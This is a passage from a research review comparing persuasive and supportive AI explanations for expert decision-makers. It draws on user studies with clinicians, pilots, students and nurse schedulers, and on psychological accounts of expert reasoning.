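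Haag found no significant difference in accuracy between types of explanation (p = .49). The gain was 0.11 for feature weights and similar displays, 0.07 for examples of similar cases, and −0.02 for explanations of what would have to change for the AI to change its answer. The analysis did not treat written rationales as their own type or distinguish experts from lay people. Because these results concern accuracy, they don't contradict the finding that texts changed more minds than highlighting did.

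### Visual puzzles and logic questions

If the type of explanation matters little on average, the task may matter more. The three experiments by Cohen and colleagues, all on students, suggest that it does.

In the first study, described earlier, explanations of the AI's answers to visual puzzles raised students' confidence but not their accuracy. A later analysis separated the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, 33.7% of the students' answers were correct both before and after the explanation. When it was right, the share fell slightly, from 64.8% to 62.0%. In those cases, a correct answer is one that matches the AI's, so the explanations did not raise agreement with correct advice. They mostly made students surer of decisions they had already made.

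The other two experiments gave separate groups of 20 students different kinds of support, always with an AI that was right 60% of the time. One used ten visual puzzles, and the other used ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In these questions, the reader has to decide, for example, which statement weakens an argument.

| Support | Accuracy on puzzles | Accuracy on logic questions |
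|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6% | not tested |
| AI's answer only | 53.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI-written rationale | 57.0% | 72.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 60.5% | 47.0% |
| Answer and heat map | 55.0% | not tested |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | not tested | 55.5% |

On the logic questions, the group with AI-written rationales was the only one to beat the AI. It also had the highest error recovery, although at 47.5%, students still missed over half of the AI's mistakes. If the rationales had only persuaded students to agree, recovery would have been lower than with the AI's answer alone.

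The puzzle results were less favourable, but also less certain. Cohen and colleagues titled the first version of their paper "The Persuasion Paradox", their term for fluent explanations raising confidence and reliance without reliably improving accuracy. Their most striking evidence was that students recovered from errors less than half as often with written rationales as with probabilities. The first version reported a highly significant difference in recovery, but its test appears to have counted a simulated policy as an extra group. That policy accepted the AI's clearer answers and otherwise kept the student's. In the current version, the difference is not significant (p = .055).

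Another difficulty with the puzzle comparison is that the AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot in some groups than in others. The rationales and the probabilities came from different AI models, and the researchers chose ten puzzles separately for each group to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%.

### Whether the reader can check

The most useful explanation of the difference is that readers could check the reasoning more easily on the logic questions than on the puzzles. If a rationale for rejecting an option is that the passage says "most" and the option says "all", the reader can look back at the passage to check. If a rationale for a visual puzzle is that the number of triangles rises by one in each row, the reader has to turn that sentence back into shapes and compare them with eight small pictures. Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest that words help with verbal tasks but add mental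 work to visual ones.

Neither account is proven, because the rationales differed. For the puzzles, the researchers asked a language model to explain the best choice in a few lines. For the logic questions, they asked a different, newer model to briefly explain every option, and showed students its text unedited. Those explanations were closer to supportive than to persuasive. A student who doubted the AI's answer could read about the other options, which may be why recovery went up. The expert-written explanations were also verbal and covered the same questions, yet accuracy with them was 17 points lower, so the match between verbal explanations and a verbal task can't fully explain the results.

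*In Search of Verifiability* uses a maze to make the general case for checking. If an AI answers only that there is a way through, a person must either trust the answer or solve the maze. If the AI draws its path, the person can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. Because checking a path is faster than finding one, the person can catch the AI's errors even when the AI is less accurate than they are. A path that crosses a wall shows that the AI's reason is bad, but the maze may still have a way through.

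Most explanations don't let people check the AI's answer. For example, a list of the words that made an AI call a review positive only describes how the AI reached its answer. The same paper sorts 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed checking and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They did in all five results with checkable explanations, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people with explanations did no better than people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

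The pattern is very consistent, but the paper sorted results that were already published, and how far an explanation can be checked is partly a judgement. Two of the three awkward results come from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), where explanations increased reliance even when the AI was wrong. One of those two used the expert-written explanations of logic questions that Cohen and colleagues later borrowed, which *In Search of Verifiability* classes as not checkable. So an explanation isn't checkable just because it is about a logic question. It also has to point the reader to something that would settle the matter.

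*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. Participants, who were not experts, checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a language model's justification of each detail. The paragraphs and the justification both saved time compared with the full article. Judgements made with the paragraphs were about as accurate as those made with the full article, but people who relied on the justification accepted more details and caught fewer errors.

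A reader can compare an answer with a paragraph from the article, but to accept a justification, the reader has to believe a further claim by an AI. The difference between the two may understate the danger of justifications, because the language model sometimes ignored its instructions and explained why a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those texts. They also found preliminary signs that over-reliance was worse for complex answers, and they think showing the full article may be safer in those cases.

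An explanation may not help people who can check the answer themselves. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates whether an AI's answers to competition mathematics problems were right. The students judged 83.6% correctly from the answer alone and 80.9% when they also saw the AI's working. They were good enough at mathematics to check the answers themselves, so the working added little.

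Better AI models may not solve this. Zhu and colleagues also used language models as stand-ins for human readers, and found that explanations from more accurate models tended to be worse at helping the stand-ins tell right answers from wrong ones. The stand-ins got worse mainly at judging the wrong answers. Part of the cause may be training on human preferences, which makes all of a model's answers more fluent, including the wrong ones. Rewording the explanations did not help. In mathematics, it did help to rewrite them to expose any inconsistencies between the answer and the model's other attempts at the same problem.

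Expertise could therefore make an explanation more useful or less useful. A radiologist who reads that there is a break near the wrist can look at that part of the X-ray again and judge the claim, which most lay people could not do. But the radiologist might have seen the break without help, and then the explanation adds little except confidence. An explanation helps most when it directs experts to evidence they missed and can judge for themselves.

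## Which explanations experts say they prefer

Researchers have asked doctors, nurses and bankers to rate explanations, but apparently never to choose directly between supportive and persuasive ones. Experts might be expected to prefer explanations that direct them to evidence they can judge, if those help most, but this seems not to have been tested directly. The existing studies compare formats, such as text and heat maps, or interfaces, such as a fixed page and one the user can query. Their results are relevant to the two styles only where a format or interface resembles one of them.

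Experts have also had few supportive explanations to rate. In the 1970s and 1980s, medical programs such as Mycin drew conclusions by applying rules. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues write in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) that the first systems to explain themselves largely aimed to put the program's internal goals and strategies into words. Most explanations experts have rated since then also account for the software's output. A doctor who ranks three of these may have wanted a different kind of explanation that wasn't offered.

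### The closest comparisons

In *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making*, Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero (2026) gave 17 clinicians an AI that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For three patients, the clinicians used an "explanatory" interface, which showed a fixed summary of the most important features and a text interpreting them in clinical terms. For three others, they used an "exploratory" interface, which let them query the model in several ways. The AI was wrong about one patient in each set.

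The exploratory interface gives the expert more control, which is one of the things Koon wants from a supportive tool. But the clinicians found it harder to use, rating its usability 71.3 out of 100, compared with 85.9 for the fixed summary. The fixed summary also took less time and mental effort.

Both interfaces explained the AI's prediction, so the clinicians were mainly comparing reading a page with working through one. Their preference therefore does not show that they favor persuasive explanations. Several of them independently suggested combining the two interfaces.

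The interface that was easier to use did not lead to worse decisions. Clinicians were right in 72.5% of cases with the fixed summary and 74.5% with the exploratory interface, a difference of one decision in 51. When the AI was wrong, 65% resisted its advice with the summary and 47% with the exploratory interface. The less experienced clinicians accounted for this difference. Of those who had worked in intensive care, 86% resisted the wrong advice with either interface. Among the others, 50% resisted it with the summary and 20% with the exploratory interface. These percentages fit a group of seven experienced clinicians and ten others, which would mean that the drop among the less experienced was from five people to two. The sample is far too small to settle whether control over an explanation makes people more critical of it, but these results give no reason to think it does.

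A study of credit decisions tested explanations that are closer in content to the supportive style. They consist of arguments that support or attack one another, so the reader can see both sides. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Tabular Data in Healthcare* (Santana-Velásquez, Salazar-Sánchez and Duitama, 2026) reports that 134 banking experts rated these explanations 4.09 out of 5 for reasonableness, compared with 2.65 for explanations based on features. The lead over a rival model was smaller for helpfulness, at 4.35 to 3.90.

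This is the best evidence that experts like two-sided explanations, but it isn't strong. The figures are second-hand, from a review that gives its sample as 15 studies in one place and 13 in another. The arguments also used concepts chosen to be easy to understand, so the bankers may have liked them more for their vocabulary than for presenting both sides.

### Clinical terms and feature weights

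The vocabulary of an explanation seems to matter to doctors too. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) describes an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions about written cases before and after seeing the AI's advice, which came alone, with SHAP feature weights, or with a clinical explanation. The doctors accepted the advice most when it came with the clinical explanation.

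This result does not establish that experts prefer supportive explanations. An explanation can describe the patient in clinical terms, rather than list the model's feature weights, and still be persuasive, as the text about the invented embolism patient was. Persuasive explanations are also meant to increase acceptance, and the doctors' trust, satisfaction and usability ratings all correlated with how far they accepted the advice. Those correlations don't show whether the explanation with the highest acceptance would also have helped doctors reject bad advice.

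Doctors may dislike feature weights partly because the weights can contradict medical judgement. Santana-Velásquez and colleagues describe a test in which three doctors ranked the factors that matter for predicting a stroke. For models based on decision trees, SHAP's ranking correlated negatively with theirs, so the factors they considered most important tended to rank low. The ranking from a simplified decision tree that imitated the model matched the doctors' much better, with a correlation of about 0.62. Three doctors are a very small sample. Also, if the model did rely on odd factors, doctors would be better off knowing that than reading an explanation they agree with.

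Feature weights did better against less familiar rivals. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 hospital nurses and physicians five patients whom a model had flagged as likely to die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each patient, the clinicians saw three explanations:

- feature weights for the most important readings;
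- a counterfactual explanation, showing which readings would have to be different for the model to remove the flag;
- a rule, listing a few readings that were enough on their own to trigger the flag.

The clinicians rated their agreement that each explanation had increased their trust in the model, on a scale from −2 to +2. The averages were 0.54 for the weights, 0.37 for the counterfactual and 0.30 for the rule. The clinicians also found the weights easiest to understand. The differences were small, and in the final questionnaire the only significant difference left was that clinicians felt the weights had influenced them more.

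Eighteen of the 39 clinicians wanted to see several types of explanation together, but 30 wanted to see only the few most important features. This preference for short explanations is hard to meet with supportive explanations, which have to cover the evidence for and against several answers.

Physicians considered explanations more important after using them, while nurses' opinions didn't change. Brown and colleagues suggest that physicians use explanations to reason through diagnoses and treatments, whereas nurses more often follow set protocols. If so, demand for supportive explanations should be highest in jobs that rely most on individual judgement.

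The study can't show which explanation is best when the AI is wrong. The model had flagged all five patients, and a specialist had confirmed that they looked high-risk, so the clinicians had no false alarm to catch. Only 39 of the 62 people who started the survey finished it, and those who dropped out may have been less fond of explanations.

### Asking experts what they want

When asked about explanations in general, health professionals give answers that sound more like the supportive style. Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez (2026), in *Towards HCXAI*, collected questionnaires from 41 professionals, concentrated in the Spanish region of Navarre, and interviewed six. Respondents ranked clinical validation and the handling of bias above explanations as reasons to trust an AI system, but they consistently wanted explanations as a tool to support them.

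This fits the idea that experts want help with their work more than reasons to believe the AI. But only 21 of the 41 had used AI before, so nearly half were describing something they had never tried. Recruiting by email may also have attracted people already interested in AI.

The word "support" is ambiguous here too, since experts in interviews wanted explanations to confirm their views as well as challenge them. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, seven clinicians wanted explanations that fit their mental model, which a confirming explanation would do well, and four wanted explanations that could either reinforce or challenge their view. One HIV clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* expected to open an explanation mainly when the AI disagreed.

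Researchers can't fill these gaps by asking lay people. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients responded to clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than the physicians were.

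Preferences depend on the task as well as the person. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes two online experiments in which an AI judged from photographs whether meals were high in fat. It explained its answers by showing similar meals or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. Participants preferred the similar meals and trusted them more when they only had to predict the AI's answer, but favoured the ingredient lists on both measures when they had to judge the fat content themselves. In that second task, they were still better at spotting the AI's errors when shown similar meals.

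People's favourite explanation changed when they had a decision to make, and their new favourite wasn't the one that best protected them from mistakes. The clinicians in the study by Brown and colleagues rated explanations without having to decide how to treat anyone, so their ranking might also change on a ward.

### The text that doctors ranked first

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest comparison of the explanations medically trained people like with the explanations that help them.

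The 85 participants were doctors and medical students with training in reading chest X-rays, but the study did not target specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays. For every image, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The AI was right 70% of the time.

Participants saw 20 images with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a short text and 20 with both. The researchers told them that each type of display came from a different AI model, although the same model made all the predictions. It had learned to write the texts from real radiology reports, so they had the tone of ordinary reports. But it wrote each text to fit the finding it had already predicted, so the texts are mostly persuasive rather than supportive.

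At the end, participants ranked the four displays.

| Display | Ranked first | Ranked last | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 38.9% | 2.2% | 1.85 |
| Text and heat map | 40.0% | 8.9% | 2.05 |
| No explanation | 14.4% | 47.8% | 2.98 |
| Heat map | 6.7% | 41.1% | 3.11 |

They also rated text highest on all five qualities the researchers asked about. On average, they thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text.

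When the AI was wrong, error recovery was 7.3 percentage points lower with the popular text than with the text and heat map together, and 6.2 points lower than with the heat map alone. These differences were significant at the 5% level, before any correction for the number of comparisons.

The most dangerous texts were largely accurate. Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained, regardless of whether the AI's suggestion was right. For example, a text might correctly describe a shadow on the lung but wrongly attribute it to bleeding. When wrong advice came with one of the more accurate texts, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with it than when they saw no explanation. A doctor who checks such a text against the image will find that much of it is true, so being able to check an explanation protects less than it seems to.

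Participants were also more forgiving of errors in text explanations than in heat maps. When the AI's advice was right but its explanation contained many errors, they did 6.6 points better with text because they still agreed with the AI.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, a 7.3-point drop in accuracy on wrong advice lowers overall accuracy by only about 2.2 points, and a 3.1-point rise on correct advice offsets it. A hospital that looked only at satisfaction and overall accuracy would conclude that the popular display did no harm.

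Preference still had some value as a guide. Participants ranked the combination of text and heat map first slightly more often than the text alone, and it was also the most helpful display when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. In those cases, accuracy with the combination was 7.1 points higher than with the text alone and 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. But participants didn't recognize the value of the heat map. They liked it least on its own, yet adding it to the text made them better at catching errors.

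After each case, participants also rated how useful the explanation had been, and they again rated text highest. But Kayser and colleagues found no significant difference between the displays in how far these ratings differed from the explanations' actual usefulness. The evidence that people misjudge text in particular is therefore weaker than the ranking suggests.

Later work suggests that the effect depends on training. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, who used an AI dermatology tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Participants with more clinical training were much less likely to be persuaded by a polished explanation of a wrong diagnosis, though training didn't eliminate the effect. Kayser and colleagues tested students and doctors outside radiology, so specialists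 might resist a wrong text better than those participants did, but they might still like it just as much.

### Explanations that planners welcomed

Experts can also prefer explanations that don't change their decisions. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that suggests changes to a hospital ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off when a shift has too many staff. The 16 participants were 12 ward managers or assistant managers, who plan shifts, and four nurses. They accepted or declined six suggestions with explanations and six without, while wearing glasses that tracked where they looked. Each explanation gave only the benefit of the change, in a few words such as "reduction of overstaffing".

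Of the participants' 49 comments on explanations, 32 were positive and four negative, and several participants said that explanations made them trust the system more or made them more willing to follow it. But with explanations, they accepted an average of 4.50 of the six suggestions, compared with 4.44 without. Their confidence was also almost the same, at 5.75 and 5.69 out of 7. The study had 16 participants, so it could have missed a small or moderate effect.

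Participants' questionnaires after using each version showed no significant difference in trust, user experience or ratings of the explanations. Three participants did not notice the explanations at all. People who praise explanations when an interviewer brings them up may barely notice whether they have them.

The explanations did change where people looked. The typical share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the schedule itself fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations replaced checking and served as reassurance. If so, this is worrying, because the explanations leave out the downsides of a change, such as a nurse losing a weekend they had asked for.

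People may have spent a larger share of their time on the suggestions only because the explanations added text there, which left a smaller share for the schedule. They still gave the schedule most of their attention, and the absolute time they spent on it did not reliably change. The study did not score the suggestions as right or wrong, so it can't show whether people checked them less well.

The experiment also tested an honest display of uncertainty, which a supportive explanation ought to include. The system forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent, and one version drew a shaded band around each forecast to show the range of likely values. Participants' confidence in their decisions was 5.00 out of 7 without the band and 3.94 with it. Of 44 comments on the uncertainty display, 23 were negative and five were positive. One planner said that "it's not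 much use to me if the program says that it's uncertain".

Many participants had misread the band, taking its highest point rather than its widest as the most uncertain day. A written note on how to read it did not solve the problem. They may therefore have disliked the chart more than the idea of showing uncertainty. The same planner said that high uncertainty about absences would be a reason to schedule extra staff, which is the kind of reasoning the band was meant to support. But experts may well choose a clear forecast over one that is honest but confusing.

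### Fluency as a rival explanation

These ratings suggest that clinicians tend to favour explanations that are brief, easy to use and written in the language of their work, but they don't show that experts prefer supportive explanations. A supportive explanation can have all these qualities, but a persuasive one can have them more easily because it defends only one answer. The texts ranked highest in the X-ray study mostly defended a single answer.

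The bankers' ratings and the Spanish questionnaire suggest that experts prefer supportive explanations. Neither shows whether the experts liked the balanced evidence, the familiar terms or just having help, so the preference is plausible but unproven.

A better test would give experts a persuasive and a supportive explanation about the same patient, equally long and well written. Some of the AI's answers would have to be wrong. The researchers should ask experts which explanation they prefer both before and after revealing the correct diagnosis, because doctors may admire a persuasive explanation until they learn that it was wrong.

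## Why experts start from their own judgement

If experts do prefer supportive explanations, a likely reason is that they have already begun to form their own answer by the time they read the AI's. Psychologists have several accounts of how experts do this. In all of them, a defence of someone else's answer fits badly with how the expert is reasoning, though a balanced list of evidence doesn't always fit much better.

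### How experts reach an answer

In the 1970s, Arthur Elstein and other researchers watched physicians think aloud while examining people playing patients. According to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, they found that physicians think of one or a few hypotheses early on, then gather information to confirm or refute them. A doctor who meets the breathless man from the invented case might think of pneumonia and embolism within a minute, then order a CT scan to find out which is right.

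This doctor needs findings that distinguish the two diseases. A persuasive explanation for embolism cites the fast pulse and low oxygen, which fit pneumonia equally well. It could still help by naming a disease the doctor had missed, because later studies found that medical students test hypotheses the same way as experts, and that experts do better because their hypotheses are better. But the AI could give the doctor that help by naming the disease without arguing for it.

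Some critics doubted that doctors were testing hypotheses at all. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* quotes Christine McGuire, who pointed out in 1985 that the supposed hypotheses "pop" into a doctor's head within moments. She thought this looked more like pattern matching.

The theory of illness scripts, which *Clinical reasoning in pharmacy* traces to work by Feltovich and Barrows in the 1980s, describes such patterns. A script is a doctor's knowledge of what makes a disease likely, what goes wrong in the body and what the consequences are. A script for gout might include a middle-aged man on water tablets, uric acid crystals in a joint, and a big toe that turns red and painful overnight. According to *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning*, the first few cues bring a script to mind automatically. The doctor then has expectations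 about the patient and checks how well the other facts fit them.

A doctor who has already recognised gout learns nothing from an argument that the toe is red and painful. A fact that points to a different diagnosis would be more useful. For example, a fresh cut on the foot suggests an infection, but an explanation meant to persuade the doctor that the patient has gout would play down the cut.

Experts outside medicine also rely on recognition. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire commanders with an average of 23 years' experience, each about a difficult incident. The interviews covered 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. There was any sign that the commander had compared options side by side in fewer than 12% of them. In over 80%, the commander recognised the situation as typical and knew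 what to do. According to an account on a USDA Forest Service page, the firefighters quickly thought of one option, evaluated it, and went ahead if it seemed workable, though they insisted that they had never made any decisions.

For example, a commander who sees fire in one upstairs room might think at once of sending a crew up the stairs, and check only whether the stairs will hold. To use an argument for going in through the window, the commander would have to compare two plans, perhaps with no time to do so. A warning that the stairs are burning is easier to use because it concerns the plan the commander already has. Supportive designs that give evidence for and against every option have the same problem as the argument for the window, because they also require users to compare options.

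The interviews relied on commanders' memories, and they show how commanders decide but not whether their decisions were good. But Klein and colleagues probably did not steer commanders towards recognition, because they asked about deliberate comparison first and looked for other accounts only when they didn't find it.

### Eight kinds of AI information in intensive care

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, studied how AI information affects an expert's reasoning as it happens. They chose sepsis treatment, in which doctors balance intravenous fluids, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid). Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and guidelines don't settle how much fluid is right for each patient.

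The researchers joined six care teams on morning rounds in four hospitals and interviewed some of the clinicians. The teams mostly wanted help with complex patients, so the researchers picked four such patients from real hospital records. Then 25 physicians planned treatment for all four while thinking aloud. They were fellows, who had finished their general training and were just starting to make treatment decisions on their own. Each had an AI display for three patients and none for the fourth.

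The AI found the 100 most similar past patients, and the displays combined eight kinds of information drawn from them.

| Information | What it did to physicians' reasoning |
|---|---|
| Features the patient shared with similar patients | Nothing the researchers could observe |
| Features that were unusual for such patients | Sent physicians back to make sense of conflicting signs |
| Risk of death or of needing vasopressors | A high or low risk made them surer of their plan, and a middling one led them to test the patient's response, for example with a little fluid |
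| Whether the risk depended on the treatment | A difference helped them choose or made them doubt their plan, and no difference reassured them that several plans were acceptable |
| How often doctors had used a treatment | A common treatment reassured them, and a rare one made them think again |
| Whether most doctors had chosen the same plan | A consensus settled some choices, though some physicians rejected it, and a lack of one made them comfortable choosing for themselves |
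| Mention of a possible treatment | Made them consider it |
| A recommended plan | They adopted it, adapted it, or rejected it and gave reasons |

The unusual features gave the clearest example of support. One patient's record listed an old heart valve disease, a reason to limit fluids, but her latest heart scan showed no sign of it. The AI flagged the disease to five physicians, and four of them looked for further evidence and decided that she could take more fluid. The six physicians without AI for this patient all gave her a litre or less. The flag was a reason to give less fluid, so it helped by making physicians check, not by persuading them.

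Just mentioning a treatment could also change decisions. For another patient, 12 of the 19 physicians with an AI display considered diuretics, compared with one of the six without AI. Nine of those 12 gave them. An AI can therefore influence experts a good deal without arguing for anything, so listing options in a supportive display isn't neutral.

All six physicians who saw a recommendation to withdraw one patient's second vasopressor accepted it, but most of the physicians who didn't see it were also leaning toward withdrawing the drug. Physicians rarely accepted information that contradicted their first assessment, and when they did, it was because the surprise had led them to a new explanation of their own.

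Physicians valued the AI's information most when guidelines left them a choice, such as how much fluid to give or when to stop a treatment. One clinician called their unit "an evidence-free zone". When guidelines did settle a decision, physicians wanted the AI only to confirm that they were following the guidelines. Several wanted to form their own impression before seeing what the AI had flagged. Physicians also wanted help with the options they were already considering, and one asked for a system that would predict those options and delete the rest. For complex patients, they trusted outcome data from similar patients more than broad recommendations.

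The study can't show whether any of this improved treatment, because the cases had no agreed right answers. Each display produced only five or six decisions per patient, and most displays mixed several kinds of information. None contained a written argument, so the study did not compare persuasive and supportive explanations.

### Pilots who plan before the emergency

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) compared forward reasoning, in which a person works from the situation to a decision, with backward reasoning, in which the person starts from a recommended answer and checks whether the facts support it.

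The researchers put 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator and had them choose where to land when they could not reach their destination. All the pilots had a table of nearby airports. One group had no AI. Another group received up to three recommended airports once the emergency began. A third group had "continuous support", which highlighted possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, from normal flight onwards but never recommended an airport. The fourth group had highlights during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

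In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport, and the system favoured Hanover. Hanover looked sensible, but the system did not account for traffic, and other flights bound for Hamburg would soon fill it.

| Support | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Continuous support, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

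Only the difference between recommendations and no AI was statistically significant. The differences among the three AI versions could easily be due to chance. Still, in the group with recommendations alone, three pilots set the recommendations aside and came up with their own options, and the only two who thought of the traffic were among those three.

Continuous support could also mislead pilots. It marked slightly wet runways in red at some airports, including Berlin, which was a better choice than Hanover. One pilot knew that the water didn't matter but considered Hanover anyway because of the red.

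Thinking ahead did not seem to slow pilots down. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots who had continuous support followed by recommendations decided 82 seconds faster on average than those who had recommendations alone, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = .073). Many had already chosen Casablanca for an urgent landing, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan.

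Seventeen of the 32 pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. All 32 accepted the highlights. The most popular feature was the table, which 30 praised for bringing the relevant facts together.

### When experts open an explanation

Clinicians in two interview studies suggested that they would consult an explanation when their own judgement differed from the AI's. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, 16 staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers, tried a mock-up of an AI tool that rated the risk that treatment would fail to control the virus in three hypothetical patients. The HIV clinician mentioned earlier expected to open explanations mainly when disagreeing with the AI, for example if it rated as high-risk a patient whom the clinician would have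 called moderate or low.

This habit is reasonable if the clinician and the AI make different mistakes. Suppose there are two possible answers, the clinician and the AI are each right in 80% of cases, and their errors are independent. They agree in 68% of cases, and the shared answer is right in 94% of those. In the other 32%, each is right half the time, so reading an explanation should help most in these cases. But if they tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right, and when they agree on a wrong answer, the clinician never opens the explanation that might have exposed the error.

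*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* similarly suggests that senior clinicians may use AI mainly to confirm their views, and look at explanations when the output is new or unexpected. It draws on interviews with 14 critical-care doctors and nurses in Australia, half of whom had more than 20 years' experience. The suggestion is closer to a prediction than an observation, because only two of the 14 mentioned that experience affects the need for explanations, and the decision tools they had used did not involve AI.

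The interviewers also showed the clinicians alerts that had correctly predicted a patient's decline. Each alert came with two explanations that gave different reasons or ranked them differently. The clinicians didn't much mind the differences as long as the alert was right. Twelve said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and should be weighed alongside everything else they knew. These clinicians treat an alert as a reason to start investigating, and the explanation doesn't have to persuade them.

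### Knowledge, responsibility and control

One reason for wanting support instead of persuasion is that experts already know the obvious arguments. An HIV clinician said they did not need a risk assessment because they could look at the patient's viral load, the amount of virus in the blood. They wanted something they could act on. A nurse in the critical-care interviews similarly said everyone knows that patients who stay longer face more complications, so an explanation that lists length of stay adds little. In the sepsis study, the features a patient shared with similar patients had no visible effect, although they appeared in only about 11 decisions. But this is an objection to obvious explanations, and a persuasive explanation that opened with a blood test the expert had overlooked would still be useful.

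Experts also have information that the AI lacks. The HIV staff stressed homelessness, money and family support, but the model's training data lacked information on housing and income. In the sepsis study, one physician suspected that a patient's kidneys were failing because of liver disease, and doubted that the AI had the data to advise on such a case. The pilots' experience with Hanover shows how much a missing fact can matter. An AI can't mention a fact it doesn't have, so experts can't tell from a fluent defence of its answer that anything is missing. A supportive explanation omits the same fact, but the expert may think of it if the system asks for their view first. Experts' knowledge can also mislead them. One HIV clinician who named housing as a risk added that some homeless patients are very good at taking their medicine.

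Responsibility may also lead experts to start from their own judgement, but this is less certain. The HIV staff who prescribed treatment were more likely than their colleagues to worry about liability and about who had the authority to decide. A person who has to answer for a decision needs reasons they understand and can defend. However, the same pressure could make a persuasive explanation attractive, since it offers a ready-made justification. None of these studies varied how responsible the experts were, so they can't show which effect is stronger.

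Experts' wish for control is easier to see. One pilot with continuous support said, "I'm using the system, not that the system is using me." In *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) interviewed scientists who used AI software. One was open to full automation but pointed out that checking results by hand doesn't take long. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five Danish psychologists. One said of chatbot-style AI, "I trust my own interpretation of the idea."

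The tool Kelly and colleagues tested is also one of the closest to a supportive explanation in content. It predicted which treatment would suit a patient, then listed the facts for and against that prediction. The researchers concluded that giving both sides built trust because it mirrored clinical reasoning, but the psychologists had no one-sided version to compare it with.

Giving experts more control can make a tool harder to use. Clinicians had more difficulty with an exploratory interface than with a fixed summary. The 17 pilots who wanted recommendations seemed willing to give up some control.

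### Overconfidence, status and comfort

Experts may also prefer to start from their own judgement because they overrate it. Sivaraman and colleagues chose four sepsis patients whose cases were complex, but many of the physicians thought the cases were straightforward and so were less open to help. Some ignored predicted outcomes that they couldn't explain. One dismissed the treatment most doctors had chosen, suggesting that those doctors had felt compelled to act when waiting would have been enough. This confidence may be misplaced, because even experts often treat sepsis less well than they could.

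Experts may also be right to start from their own judgement. Earlier AI systems for sepsis recommended treatments that made no sense, so a physician who had heard of them would have good reason to be wary. But none of these studies compared experts' confidence with their accuracy. None checked, for instance, whether the HIV clinician who relied on viral load could predict failure as well as the model. Some experts also wanted a check on their judgement. One intensive care clinician wished for something that would interrupt their mental shortcuts and prompt them to pause.

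Experts may also start from their own judgement to protect their professional status. The HIV study describes explanations as a way for clinicians to negotiate authority with the AI, and prescribers voiced more scepticism than support staff did. Prescribers have more status to protect but also carry more of the liability, so either could explain their scepticism. A junior doctor in the critical-care interviews predicted that AI tools would become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data they can see more than someone's intuition. That would weaken a senior colleague whose influence rests on intuition. Concern for status can also keep experts from using AI at all. The scientists Simkute interviewed did not ask for help with the software because they were embarrassed to struggle with basic tasks.

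Experts also find it reassuring when an AI agrees with them. Twelve of the 14 critical-care clinicians linked trust in an AI to how well it matched their own thinking, and several sepsis physicians felt reassured when the display matched their plan. When the system didn't recommend the airport they favoured, some pilots relaxed or removed its criteria until it did, then took the result as confirmation. They may have had good reasons to change the criteria, but agreement obtained this way is little evidence that the choice is right. In the earlier example, independent agreement raised the chance of being right from 80% to 94%. If the expert adjusts the system until it agrees, the chance stays at 80%, although the expert may feel just as reassured. One pilot could not get the system to agree, which made him think further.

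Aviation already has a remedy for this kind of false agreement. One pilot explained that a captain shouldn't name their choice of airport before asking the first officer, who would probably go along with it. Asking first gives the crew two separate opinions. An expert who forms a judgement before seeing the AI's answer gets the same benefit, even if their motive is pride.

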